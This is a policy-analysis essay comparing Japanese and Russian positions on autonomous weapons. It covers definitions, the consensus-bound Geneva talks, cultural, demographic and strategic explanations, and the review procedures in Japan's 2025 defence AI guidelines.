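# Japan and Russia on autonomy in weapons: culture, population and strategic weakness

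## The two countries, the question and the terms

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention, and Japan and Russia have taken different public positions on them. By November 2026 the Japanese government had pledged not to develop lethal weapons that work with no human involvement, but it was also buying drones in quantity, including 3D-printed interceptors for which its procurement agency had signed a mass-production agreement (Chavez, 2026, *Japan approves mass production of 3D-printed interceptor drones*). Russian forces had probably already used a drone in Ukraine, the V2U, that picks its own targets, and at a UN weapons conference that month Russian diplomats refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a text on future rules, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold,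 2026), a newsletter from a group that campaigns for a treaty.

Possible explanations for the difference between the two countries include Japan's postwar pacifism, the shrinking number of young people in both, and each one's weakness against the rivals it plans for. Alliances, the type of government and the war may explain as much or more.

The two countries also differ less sharply than they appear to. Japanese diplomats have asked for "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones, and Russian officials say that humans stay responsible for the use of force. The same ministry can show both restraint, meaning a limit that a state accepts on machine decisions in the use of force, and ambition, meaning the effort to build or field systems capable of such decisions.

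### Autonomy, function by function

Engineers can automate some of a weapon's tasks and leave others to a person, so it helps to consider each task separately. Suppose a crew launches a small propeller drone carrying a camera and an explosive charge toward a road twenty kilometers away, where they expect enemy trucks. If the drone can wait over the road before it dives, it is a loitering munition.

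To navigate, a drone's autopilot holds height and heading and follows a route by satellite signals. Jamming, which is radio interference, can block those signals or cut the link between the drone and its operator. Software can then navigate by matching the ground below against stored images. Cruise missiles have steered themselves by similar means for decades. A drone that automates only navigation has no part in choosing what it hits.

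Target recognition begins when the drone is over the road. Software compares the camera picture with patterns from its training images and gives each shape a label and a score, such as "truck, 0.87". The score is a statistical guess, and a civilian bus in bad light may score as high as an army truck. If three trucks are in view, target selection means choosing one or none of them, and the rule may be as crude as taking the highest score. The decision to attack comes last, and the drone then dives and detonates its charge.

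The same drone, with the same camera and chip, can run in several ways.

| What the crew does | What the software does | Autonomous weapon system? |
|---|---|---|
| Steers by video until impact | Keeps the drone stable | No |
| Marks one truck on the screen and orders the strike | Follows that truck to impact, even if the link drops | No |
| Approves or rejects the truck that the software proposes | Recognizes and selects, but dives only after approval | No |
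| Watches, and can press stop | Recognizes, selects and dives unless someone intervenes | Yes |
| Nothing after launch | Recognizes, selects and dives | Yes |

*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a news report from Japan's 日本時事新聞, summarizes the working definition that government experts adopted in Geneva in September 2026. The definition covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, but excludes cases where the person who plans or carries out the attack fixes the specific target and the timing. People most often misclassify the drone that follows a truck its operator has marked. Many products advertised as using AI only follow a marked target. They are hard to tell from a fully autonomous version from the outside, because the difference may be a software setting that a photograph of the wreckage does not show.

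Having to approve an attack is different from being able to stop one. If jamming cuts the link, a drone that needs the operator's approval never attacks, but one that attacks unless the operator stops it goes ahead. Even with a working link, the operator may not have time to step in. A dive from 300 meters up at 40 meters a second lasts seven and a half seconds, and an operator watching several drones may not spot a mistake before impact.

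Hamilton and Hepworth write in *Book Review*, an Australian Army journal's review of a book on military AI, that Ukraine's experience points to human oversight becoming a "formality" that holds autonomous systems back. Jamming puts the same pressure on human oversight in any army that fights with drones, including Russia's.

Decision-support software gathers reports from radars, satellites and drones, marks probable targets on a map, and may rank them or recommend which unit should fire. It is not an autonomous weapon system, because people give the order and a separate weapon carries it out. But an officer with a hundred recommendations to review in an hour has thirty-six seconds for each, and may start approving them out of trust in the machine, which psychologists call automation bias. Announcements about "military AI" often concern this kind of software, so they are poor evidence about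 a country's autonomous weapons.

Governments argue over definitions because the wording determines which weapons a rule would cover. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, describes the positions in the 2025 talks. Japan, India and Singapore wanted a definition that required all three of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, because they feared that a looser one would cover guided missiles. Most others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Russia, China, Israel and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal". Most states wanted to drop it, partly because keeping it might exclude weapons that injure people or damage property. It might also exclude interceptor drones of the type Japan is buying, which are designed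 to destroy other drones with nobody aboard.

Both governments asked for a narrower definition than most others did, though on different points. Bruun and colleagues attribute such disputes to states' vested interests in what the talks cover.

The meaning of "human control" is also unsettled. Most states in 2025 backed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already implicitly requires such control. The United States treats it as useful guidance with no legal force of its own. According to 日本時事新聞, the experts' September 2026 text lists practical measures: a responsible human chain of command, limits on the types of target and on the duration and area of an operation, and a way to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. The month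 before, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Japanese and Russian officials may mean quite different arrangements when they both say that humans remain in charge.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty of the early 1980s to which both Japan and Russia belong. Its rules on specific weapons are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. A protocol binds only the states that accept it. The convention has 128 parties, but the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, a rare ban on a weapon that armies had not yet used, had 111 in May 2026.

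CCW parties take decisions by consensus. A chair or a group of states proposes a text, delegations object or suggest changes, and the text passes only if no objections remain. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), any single country can block an agreement, and deals tend toward a low common denominator. This favors the delegation that minds failure least, because the others have to keep making concessions until that delegation stops objecting. The November 2026 conference ended that way, with "elaborate" where most delegations had wanted "negotiate".

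The Group of Governmental Experts, which despite its name consists of government delegations, has led the detailed work on autonomous weapons since 2017. It drafts and recommends but cannot make law, and the parties decide what to do with the result at their annual meeting or at a review conference. Its 2023 mandate was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" from 2024 and revised it as the sessions went on. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), but a single objector can still block a report because the group too needs consensus to adopt one.

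The group's new mandate runs to 2028, with ten days of meetings a year. A binding protocol would need agreement in the group and then among the parties, and it would bind only the states that accept it. Governments that lose patience can seek a UN General Assembly resolution, which needs only a majority but does not bind states. They can also write a treaty outside the UN with other willing states, as some did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008.

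Deciding by consensus also makes the diplomatic record harder to interpret. A government that dislikes a proposal can stay quiet if it expects another to object. If Japan is silent in a session where American and Russian diplomats are already objecting, its silence is therefore weak evidence of either support or opposition.

### Japan

Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war, and the threat or use of force, as a means of settling international disputes. Its second paragraph adds that Japan will never maintain land, sea or air forces. Japanese governments have long interpreted the article as permitting the minimum force needed for self-defense, and Japan has kept the Self-Defense Forces on that basis since 1954. In 2014 the cabinet broadened the interpretation to allow force when an attack on a close partner threatens Japan's survival.

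Article 9 of Japan's constitution limits the purposes for which the country may fight. It does not regulate how a weapon finds its target, so an autonomous drone that guards the coast is not obviously less constitutional than a crewed aircraft doing the same job. Anyone who attributes Japanese restraint on autonomy to Article 9 must also explain how pacifist habits in politics lead to a specific limit on machines.

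Japan's alliance with the United States, under a treaty of 1960, is the other constant in its defence policy. The United States has undertaken to help defend Japan, keeps tens of thousands of troops there and extends its nuclear deterrent to Japan, which has no nuclear weapons of its own. The alliance gives Japan reasons unrelated to culture to buy equipment that works with American systems and to be wary of rules that the United States rejects.

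Japan's Ministry of Defense (2026) describes the country's surroundings as at least as severe and complex as at any time since the Second World War. In the white paper that the cabinet adopted in August 2026, the government calls China the greatest strategic challenge. It also calls North Korea's missiles an "increasingly serious and pressing threat" and describes joint bomber flights and naval operations by China and Russia as a grave concern (ABC News, *Japan says combat drones key to adapting to new warfare*, 2026). The government wrote that it could not rule out a situation in East Asia like Russia's aggression against Ukraine (Defense News, *Japan's 2026 defense white paper highlights new era of crisis*, 2026).

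Japan names Russia as one of the threats it faces. The two countries never signed a peace treaty after the Second World War and still dispute islands north of Hokkaido. Japanese planners study the fighting in Ukraine and want drones partly because of what they see there. This complicates the comparison, because some of Japan's decisions about drones are reactions to what Russia and Ukraine have done.

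### Russia

Russia has more nuclear warheads than any other country and a permanent seat, with a veto, on the UN Security Council. Its partners include Belarus and North Korea, but none protects it as the United States protects Japan. "Strategic weakness" means a shortfall in people, technology, industry or conventional forces against the rivals a state plans for. Russia could be short of soldiers and modern electronics and still be very hard to coerce because of its nuclear arsenal.

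Russian troops seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Drones and the jamming that defeats them became central to the fighting on both sides. The United States, the European Union, Japan and others responded to the invasion with sanctions on Russian banks and export controls on advanced chips, machine tools and aircraft parts. The controls made supplies more expensive and less certain, but Russian manufacturers kept obtaining foreign electronics through third countries. The small commercial computers that let drones recognize targets such as trucks are harder to control than jet engines.

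The war also affects what outsiders can know. Ukrainian specialists take apart the wreckage of Russian weapons used in combat, while the Self-Defense Forces have never fought a war, so the evidence on Japan comes from budgets, policy papers and trials. The Japanese government discloses more, however. It publishes a long white paper every year and its ministers answer questions in parliament, whereas Russia keeps much of its procurement secret. Part of any apparent difference between the two countries will therefore come from differences in the available evidence.

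### How much research exists

Whether Japan and Russia are understudied depends on whether one means each country or the pair. *The Very Long Game* (Borchert, Schütz and Verbovszky, 2024) collects 25 national case studies of military AI, including a chapter on each of the two. All the chapters use the same framework, which covers how the armed forces think about AI, develop it, organize and pay for it, field it and train people to use it. Hamilton and Hepworth's review calls the book the most comprehensive analysis of its type. It picks out Ukraine, Turkey and the Netherlands as noteworthy cases, but that is little evidence of how well Japan and Russia are studied, since reviewers choose what will interest their readers.

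The volume is of limited use here because it covers military AI in general, not just autonomy in weapons, and its case studies describe the position in late 2023 and early 2024, before the V2U was publicly known and before Japan's current drone purchases. Still, when countries are sorted by motive, Japan and Russia both fall in the group that treats military AI as a response to particular rivals. If this grouping is right, facing a threat cannot by itself explain why their positions differ.

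An earlier collection, *The AI Wave in Defence Innovation* (2023), edited by Michael Raska and Richard Bitzinger, also has chapters on both. Ingvild Bode's AutoNorms project at the University of Southern Denmark comes closer to comparing the two countries. It set out to study how state practice shapes norms on autonomous weapons in the United States, China, Japan and Russia. But a comparative article the team published in 2023 covered Chinese, Russian and American practice, not Japanese.

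There is a fair amount of research on Russia alone. Samuel Bendett has followed its military robotics for years, and Anna Nadibaidze, of the AutoNorms team, wrote a 2022 article on great-power identity in the Russian position on autonomous weapons. English-language work on Japan seems thinner. "Understudied" is therefore wrong for Russia, partly right for Japan, and most accurate for the direct comparison, although a two-country study may exist in Japanese or Russian. Separate chapters on each country in one book do not fill that gap, because an explanation given for Japan, such as pacifism or a falling birth rate, need not be tested against Russia.

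## What culture, population and weakness would each predict

A falling birth rate may give a defence ministry reason to buy drones, but it does not explain why those drones should choose their own targets. Explanations based on culture or strategic weakness also need intermediate steps to connect them to a decision about autonomy in weapons.

### Japanese antimilitarism

The best-known cultural account of Japan is "Norms, Identity, and National Security in Germany and Japan", a chapter by the political scientist Thomas Berger in a 1990s book edited by Peter Katzenstein. It starts from the defeat of 1945, which discredited the army that had led the country into war. Defeat alone had not made Germany lastingly antimilitarist after 1918, but in Japan the American occupiers also put wartime leaders on trial and purged schoolbooks, and Japanese politicians on both left and right distrusted the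 army. When the Cold War pushed Japan to rearm in the 1950s, conservatives got armed forces and an American alliance in exchange for limits, including tight civilian control and a ban on sending troops abroad. Later politicians grew up with these limits and took them for granted.

Berger's best evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Japanese leaders feared that heavy American casualties would turn the United States against defending its allies, so self-interest alone gave an ally reason to send a token force. Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium sent forces, but domestic opposition stopped Japan. Those three countries were also democratic allies of the United States, so neither the alliance nor democracy alone explains Japan's restraint.

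The cultural explanation is weakest in assuming that reluctance to fight leads to support for limits on autonomous weapons. Antimilitarism could lead voters to reject weapons that kill without a human decision, but it could also lead them to prefer machines that keep Japanese soldiers out of danger. Akimoto (2019), in *International Regulation of "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (LAWS)*, found some support for the link in parliament, where one legislator called for regulation because Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack. The government still declined to back a binding ban because it was concerned about its own defence AI. Akimoto explains each part of this record with a different theory of international relations, following Katzenstein's proposal to combine explanations. This gives a fuller description, but applying a theory only to the evidence that suits it cannot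 show whether the theory is wrong.

Berger said he would consider his theory's link between culture and policy falsified if Japan made a major change in defence policy without protests, political confrontation or a change of government. He expected rapid change only after a major shock, such as an attack on Japanese cities. In late 2022 the government promised to double defence spending to 2% of GDP and to buy long-range missiles. Japanese cities had not been attacked, though Russia had invaded Ukraine that February.

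Sakaki, Maull and colleagues (2019) report in *Reluctant Warriors* that scholars broadly agree antimilitarism shaped Japanese policy but disagree considerably about how much. McClean, Dickson and colleagues (2023), in *Tom Phuong Le's Japan's Aging Peace*, debate Le's argument that Japan can arm itself better and still accept only limited uses of force. Hughes (2023) replies in *Japan's Decaying Antimilitarism Ecosystem* that politicians and the public have already weakened the old constraints. Hughes has the stronger case on defence policy in general, because Berger expected change to be "glacial", though a narrower taboo on killing by machine could still have survived.

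In the debate on Le's book, Dickson and Funabashi cite a 2022 poll in which 65% of Japanese in their twenties supported acquiring the ability to strike back at enemy territory, against 51% of those in their seventies. If antimilitarism also shapes views of autonomous weapons, opposition should be strongest among the old. Brummer and Oren write in *We Must Protect This Peace* that the defence elite wants a more active military than the public's idea of Japan allows. If they are right, official statements should be stricter than the purchases that follow them.

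### Russian military culture and status

Adamsky's *The Culture of Military Innovation* compares how the Soviet Union, the United States and Israel took up precision weapons and the electronics behind them. The Soviet Union developed the theory before it had the equipment. From the mid-1970s, officers around Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov developed the idea of a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors would find a target, a command network would pass on its position, and a long-range weapon would hit it before it moved. According to Adamsky's chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution*, the Soviet Union tested these ideas in exercises but never fully implemented them. Ogarkov fell out with the defence minister and lost his post in 1984, and the economy could not supply enough of the new weapons.

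If Russian officers have kept these habits, they should write about autonomy early and ambitiously, but the army should field it slowly. *Book Review Roundtable Russian Ways of Thinking About Deterrence* describes a similar gap in more recent Russian strategy. Ogarkov's generation also expected the new technology to increase central control. Officers who think this way should prefer software that helps headquarters assign targets, rather than cheap drones that pick their own. Widespread use of such drones, like the V2U, would therefore suggest that something else had overridden the culture.

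*Sunday Book Review The Culture of Military Innovation* (2010), on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, questions whether Adamsky's framework can predict what an army will do or only explain it afterwards. Strategic culture can also change. *Russian Strategic Culture in Retrospect* (2024) argues that the Soviet government "reinvented" the country's strategic culture after 1917, and Japan's changed just as thoroughly after 1945. Habits Adamsky found among staff officers in the 1970s may not have survived the end of the Soviet Union.

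Another cultural argument is about status. Leaders who see Russia as a great power, entitled to an equal say in world affairs, would resist rules that others had drafted and defend forums where they can block decisions. This helps predict Russia's diplomacy but has little bearing on which weapons it builds.

### Scarce labour and fear of casualties

When young people become scarce, soldiers cost more to recruit and keep, and machines become cheaper by comparison. Suppose that a drone operator costs *W* a year, and that remote control needs one operator for each drone. Autonomy lets one person supervise *n* drones but adds *k* a year to the cost of each. It saves money when

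*k* < *W*(1 − 1/*n*)

If an operator costs $60,000 and can supervise five autonomous drones, autonomy saves money as long as it adds less than $48,000 to the cost of each drone. If an operator costs $80,000, the limit is $64,000.

Automating navigation or maintenance may reduce the number of people needed without letting a drone select targets. A labour shortage therefore predicts machines in jobs that are hard to fill, such as surveillance and supply, at least as strongly as it predicts autonomous weapons. The effect also depends on how a country recruits. Japan has no conscription and competes with employers for every recruit. Russia conscripts some of its soldiers for little pay, so its military budget doesn't reflect their full cost, and a similar fall in births should affect its planners less. The difference is smaller if Russia relies on well-paid volunteers.

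Ageing can also slow automation. Dickson and Funabashi note that pensions compete with defence for money. According to *Japan's Aging Peace Review*, Le considers replacing "old bodies with new machines" but is pessimistic about Japan's ability to modernize its equipment. The East-West Center, a research institute in Hawaii, observes that Japan's military capabilities improved while its population declined, and that the decline more directly reduced the size of its forces. That pattern fits a shift from soldiers to machines, but it fits equally well with a government buying better ships and aircraft because of China.

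Fear of casualties can push a country toward autonomous weapons even when it has plenty of recruits. Leaders risk losing votes or facing unrest when soldiers die, and using machines instead reduces that risk. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons would reduce the domestic backlash against wars of aggression on weaker opponents. If small families find a death harder to bear, a low birth rate would strengthen the effect.

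But a remotely controlled drone already goes forward in a soldier's place, so fear of casualties explains the use of drones better than it explains autonomy. It is a reason to adopt autonomy mainly when operators have to work close to the front, where the enemy can find and kill them.

### Two opposite predictions from weakness

*High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (Zysk, 2023) describes Russian leaders who hope that AI will narrow the gap with the West and fear that their adversaries will develop it first. They accept that matching the United States and NATO weapon for weapon would take a long time, and see new technology as a faster way to make up for weaker conventional forces. They also oppose binding limits on autonomous weapons, which Zysk attributes partly to concern that restrictions would slow Russian development.

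Strategic weakness could also lead to restraint, because a state that expects to lose an arms race can gain by stopping it. Tsar Nicholas II called the Hague peace conference of 1899 partly because his government could not easily afford to match Austria-Hungary's new field guns.

The choice depends partly on whether the rival would obey a rule. Suppose that autonomy is worth *a* to the weaker state and *b* to its rival. Without a rule, the weaker state's net position is *a* − *b*. If it obeys a rule and the rival obeys with probability *p*, its expected position is −(1 − *p*)*b*. The rule is better for the weaker state when

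*p* > *a*/*b*

If the rival would gain twice as much from autonomy as the weaker state would, the weaker state should want a rule only if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to obey. Autonomy is hard to detect from outside, so the weaker state may think obedience unlikely and refuse a rule even if it is far behind. Anyone who uses weakness to explain both ambition and restraint therefore needs evidence of what officials believed about their rivals, because without it the explanation fits every outcome.

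The same calculation applies to Japan and China, except that American protection makes up for part of Japan's weakness. Russia's weakness also limits what its industry can deliver. Zysk lists corruption, the emigration of specialists and restricted access to foreign technology among the obstacles.

### Alliances, regimes, war and bargaining

The United States can influence Japan to do either less or more for its own defence. Berger's earlier article *From sword to chrysanthemum* describes the alliance as enabling Japan to do so little, yet American officials have often pressed it to do more. If the alliance explains Japan's position on autonomy, Japan should buy systems that connect with American ones and shift its position at the UN when Washington does. If Japan shifted first, that would count against this explanation. Russia has no protector, so the explanation does not apply to it.

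Regime type matters because Japanese ministers have to defend their decisions before parliament and voters, while the Russian government can silence critics. We would therefore expect Japan to publish more limits than Russia and to let public objections delay purchases. Zysk thinks ethical limits are unlikely to have much effect on AI development under the current Russian regime. Many democracies without Japan's history also publish rules for their armed forces, so a published limit is weak evidence of antimilitarism.

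The war gives Russia a reason for autonomy that Japan lacks, since Russia's drones have to attack through jamming. If this need drives Russian autonomy, its use should grow quickly after February 2022 and spread first where jamming is heaviest. Zysk reports that the war added urgency. Russia's weakness against NATO is older than the invasion, so the timing can help separate the effect of that weakness from the effect of the war.

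Finally, a government may oppose a treaty to keep its options open, even if it has no plan to build the weapon. This is easy in talks that run by consensus. Japan and Russia both sought narrower definitions, which this motive could explain without appeal to pacifism or great-power status.

### The predictions side by side

The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the main cause. A dash means the explanation makes no definite prediction. Japan's cells for combat use are all dashes because the Self-Defense Forces have never fought. The same letter marks cells where two or more explanations make the same prediction.

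| Explanation | Country | Doctrine | Purchases | Combat use | UN position | Public opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | Japan | Published limits on machine decisions (a) | Unarmed and defensive systems first | – | Support for binding rules (b) | Firm opposition, strongest among the old |
| Culture | Russia | Early, ambitious theory | Fielding lags behind plans (c) | Few drones that act outside central control | Opposition to binding rules (d) | – |
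| Scarce labour | Japan | Saving personnel as an aim | Machines for jobs with unfilled posts | – | – | More support when recruits are short |
| Scarce labour | Russia | Saving personnel as a lesser aim | More machines as soldiers' pay rises | One operator for several drones | – | – |
| Fear of casualties | Japan | Protecting personnel as an aim | Remote control as much as autonomy | – | – | More support if it saves soldiers |
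| Fear of casualties | Russia | Protecting personnel as an aim | Remote control as much as autonomy | Machines take the deadliest jobs first | – | More support if it saves soldiers |
| Weakness, offsetting rivals | Japan | China's strength as the reason | Cheap weapons in quantity | – | Opposition to binding rules (d) | More support as the threat grows |
| Weakness, offsetting rivals | Russia | NATO's strength as the reason | Fielding lags behind plans (c) | Use where other forces fall short | Opposition to binding rules (d) | More support as the threat grows |
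| Weakness, binding rivals | Japan | Restraint if China accepts it too | Small programmes as insurance | – | Support for binding rules (b) | Support for a treaty that covers China |
| Weakness, binding rivals | Russia | Restraint if the United States accepts it too | Small programmes as insurance | Little | Support for binding rules | Support for a treaty that covers the United States |
| Alliance | Japan | Wording close to American policy | Systems that connect with American ones | – | Shifts after American shifts | – |
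| Regime type | Japan | Published limits on machine decisions (a) | Public objections cause delays | – | Close to voters' views | Influences policy |
| Regime type | Russia | Few published limits | Secret, and fast once leaders decide | Few objections at home | Independent of public views | Little influence on policy |
| Wartime need | Japan | Lessons from Ukraine, less urgency | Trials before large orders | – | – | – |
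| Wartime need | Russia | Doctrine follows practice | Sharp rise after February 2022 | Spreads with jamming | – | More support during the war |
| Bargaining interest | Japan | Vague terms | – | – | Opposition to binding rules (d) | – |
| Bargaining interest | Russia | Vague terms | – | – | Opposition to binding rules (d) | – |

When different explanations predict the same behavior, more detailed evidence can sometimes tell them apart. Japan should accept binding rules even without China if its support comes from antimilitarism, but not if its aim is to restrain China. If Russia fields autonomous weapons faster whenever foreign chips arrive, shortages explain its lag better than military culture does. Russia's opposition to binding rules is the hardest behavior to interpret because culture, weakness and bargaining all predict it, so a UN vote does little to show which of them explains it.

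Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that surveys often find opposition to these weapons, but experiments in the United States suggest that support depends on the situation described. If Japanese opposition is a deep conviction, it should hold when researchers change the enemy or the number of soldiers at risk. If it changes with those details, threat and casualties explain it better.

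### What a comparison of two countries can settle

To isolate one cause, a researcher would want to compare two countries that are otherwise alike. Japan and Russia differ in at least six relevant ways: military culture, alliances, type of government, involvement in war, nuclear weapons and methods of recruitment. Any one of these six, or any combination of them, could explain a difference in the two countries' policies, giving 63 possible explanations (2⁶ − 1). The policy difference alone cannot rule any of them out, though closer study of the two countries can eliminate some.

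Berger's comparison of Germany and Japan was easier to make. Both had experienced defeat, occupation and an American alliance, and he could contrast them with allies that behaved differently in 1991. Japan and Russia both have fewer and fewer young people, and each faces a stronger rival, so these factors could explain a difference between them only in combination with something else. For instance, a labour shortage might lead to autonomous weapons only in a country at war.

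Two cases can, however, refute a claim that some cause always produces a given result. If antimilitarism were enough to make a government seek a binding treaty, Japan would seek one, but its diplomats ask for "effective rules" instead. If lagging in technology were enough, Russia would seek one too, but it does not. The two cases do not refute the weaker claim that antimilitarism or weakness makes support for a treaty more likely, which would take many more countries to test.

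Two cases can also show what caused a decision, if documents and dates establish the steps that led to it. Suppose a Japanese budget request for drones cites unfilled posts, and the drones then take over the work of those posts. That would be good evidence for the labour explanation, even with no second country to compare. If the ministry had chosen the drones before recruitment fell short, or assigned them to work that nobody had done before, the shortage would look more like a justification than a cause.

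## Japan's written rules on AI weapons

Japan's Defense Ministry published its first AI policy in July 2024 and gave the country's shrinking population as one reason for using AI. It issued guidelines for developing AI-equipped weapons in June 2025 and revised the 2024 policy in November 2026. Apart from weapons that are already illegal, the ministry rules out only lethal weapons that operate entirely without human involvement, and it has left itself considerable room to decide what counts as involvement.

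### The basic policy of July 2024

In its basic policy on AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), Japan's Ministry of Defense chose seven areas to concentrate on: detecting and identifying targets, collecting and analyzing intelligence, command and control, logistics, unmanned equipment, cybersecurity and office work. To detect and identify targets, software would sort the radar tracks and the satellite and aerial images that people had been sorting by hand. In command and control, it would suggest courses of action to commanders and improve targeting. In the same policy that introduced the principle of human involvement, the ministry also wanted AI to steer unmanned equipment and choose its actions, so that the equipment could operate more autonomously.

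In *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Tuesday, July 2, 2024* (Japan Ministry of Defense, 2024), Minoru Kihara gave two reasons for the policy. Warfare was changing, with cyberattacks and AI that helps commanders decide, and Japan's falling population meant that its forces had to use people more efficiently. The policy also refers to American work on AI for command systems and to China's efforts to strengthen its drones with AI. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the United States, Britain and France published defence AI policies several years before Japan did.

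The population argument is real but not specific to weapons. The ministry applies it to all seven areas, and expects AI to save labour in translation and forecasting spare-parts needs as much as in finding targets.

Under the principle of human involvement, AI supports human judgment, and whoever uses it must keep people involved. The ministry took this principle from two civilian documents. Government principles from 2019 describe AI as an advanced tool that assists people, and voluntary guidelines for businesses from April 2024 recommend bringing in human judgment at suitable moments so that AI does not produce unfair results. The ministry adapted a rule written mainly for companies instead of arguing from Japan's postwar antimilitarism, which is some evidence that antimilitarism did not produce the limit. Officials may still have found the rule easy to adopt because Japanese voters are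 wary of armed force.

The ministry also set out four conditions for a task that suits AI: a person has identified the problem, a correct answer exists, available techniques can find it, and there is enough good data to learn from. Whether a vessel is a landing craft is a factual question with a correct answer. Whether to sink it when a fishing boat is nearby has no correct answer of that kind, so under these conditions recognition is a better candidate for automation than the decision to attack.

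The fourth condition is a particular problem for Japan because its Self-Defence Forces have never fought a war and may have to train their target recognition largely on peacetime images. The ministry warns that accuracy falls when the data in use differ from the training data, and that AI is of limited use in unprecedented situations. The ministry expects to use data from patrols, intelligence, logistics and cyber defence.

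### The review steps in the guidelines of June 2025

The main statement of restraint from Japan's Ministry of Defense, its *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development*, followed on 6 June 2025. The guideline is also a means of attracting contractors. Gen Nakatani, by then the minister, said it would help to manage risk across the ministry's research programmes and let companies know what to expect, which he thought would lead to more AI in equipment (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Friday, June 6, 2025*, 2025).

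The guidelines apply mainly to projects that build a prototype, from the first concept to the end of development. The ministry uses "AI" to mean machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules a person wrote. The guidelines therefore do not cover a gun that follows fixed rules to fire at anything approaching above a certain speed, even though it selects and attacks targets by itself.

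Each project is first sorted by whether the AI's output affects any function with destructive power. If it does not, the project is low risk, and the office running it does its own assessment at ordinary progress meetings. If it does, the project goes to a legal and policy review. The ministry cancels projects that fail this review. It classes those that pass as high risk, and they then need a technical review as well.

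| Step | Main question | Who decides | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Does the AI's output affect a destructive function? | Not specified | At the concept stage | Self-assessment, or legal and policy review |
| Legal and policy review | Is the planned weapon lawful, and does it keep human judgment and command? | An internal meeting that makes overall decisions on AI equipment, with legal experts among the reviewers | Before the project starts | Cancellation, or high-risk status |
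| Technical review | Does the prototype have the functions and safeguards that the concept needs? | An internal meeting of AI specialists, which consults outside experts if necessary | Before the start, design approval, testing and operation | Not specified for a failure |

Reviewers check whether the concept complies with international humanitarian law, other international law and Japanese law. Under humanitarian law, they ask whether it avoids unnecessary suffering, attacks only military targets and prevents excessive harm to civilians, and whether the forces can take precautions from the choice of target through to the attack. On policy, they ask whether an appropriate level of human judgment can intervene within a responsible chain of command, and whether the project is a lethal autonomous weapon that operates completely without human involvement.

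The ministry treats this second ground for refusal as less permanent than the law. It says its refusal of fully autonomous lethal weapons reflects Japan's "current policy stance," which it will consider revising if international talks produce ideas it prefers. That willingness is hard to reconcile with a deep taboo on killing by machine, and more consistent with a government that wants to keep its policy in line with its partners'.

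Other parts of the guidelines also support the alliance explanation. The ministry cites French and British opposition to fully autonomous lethal weapons, so Japan is not alone in refusing them. Its phrase about an appropriate level of human judgment closely resembles the wording of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons. An appendix recommends a Pentagon toolkit for checking AI systems, and the guidelines never mention Article 9. This support is only moderate, because officials writing for engineers might borrow a ready-made American toolkit whatever their motives.

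### A coastal attack drone under the rules

Suppose the ministry plans a propeller drone to defend an island. It carries a camera and an explosive charge, waits over the sea, and uses machine learning to recognize landing craft. The drone has two versions, which share an airframe and most of their code. In one, the software proposes a target and an operator has to approve the attack. In the other, the drone attacks whatever it recognizes as a landing craft inside an area that a commander has set.

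Japan's rules classify both versions the same way because the software's output determines where the charge goes, and so affects a destructive function even when a person makes the final decision. Both versions therefore go to the legal and policy review and cannot rely on self-assessment.

The charge is an ordinary explosive, so the question about unnecessary suffering is easy to answer. It is harder to tell landing craft from civilian boats. Suppose the software flags 95% of landing craft but also 2% of fishing boats. With ten landing craft and 200 fishing boats offshore, it flags on average 9.5 landing craft and four fishing boats, so about 30% of the flagged vessels are civilian. If an evacuation has left only five fishing boats, the share falls to about 1%. The same software could therefore be acceptable in cleared waters but unlawful in a busy fishing ground.

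How much an operator's approval helps depends on how many errors the operator notices. If operators reject three out of four wrongly flagged boats and approve every landing craft, an average of one in every 10.5 approved targets is still a fishing boat, or nearly 10%. The operator can also wait until a civilian boat has moved away from the target. Without operator approval, the commander has to make that judgment before launch, by choosing a place and time in which the drone is unlikely to meet civilians. Reviewers would have good reason to require such limits in the second version's concept.

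On the policy questions, the version that needs an operator's approval should pass, as long as the operator has the time and information to refuse. Whether the other version passes depends on how reviewers read the rule. The guidelines describe the forbidden weapon as one that lacks an appropriate level of human judgment and cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. Read literally, this forbids only weapons with both defects, and a drone that an officer launches on orders has at most the first. But under their checklist, reviewers consider whether the concept provides for both human judgment and a chain of command, so a drone with only one of them could fail.

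The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *装備品等の研究開発における責任あるＡＩ適用ガイドライン* does not make clear whether a drone that selects and attacks targets without human approval is forbidden. Its phrase for the forbidden weapon means roughly "beyond the reach of human involvement". A commander who sets the area, the duration and the type of target has been involved, and an operator with a stop button still is, so the drone could pass review. If nobody could limit or stop it after launch, reviewers would have a much stronger case for refusing it. If they refused it, the ministry would have to cancel the project.

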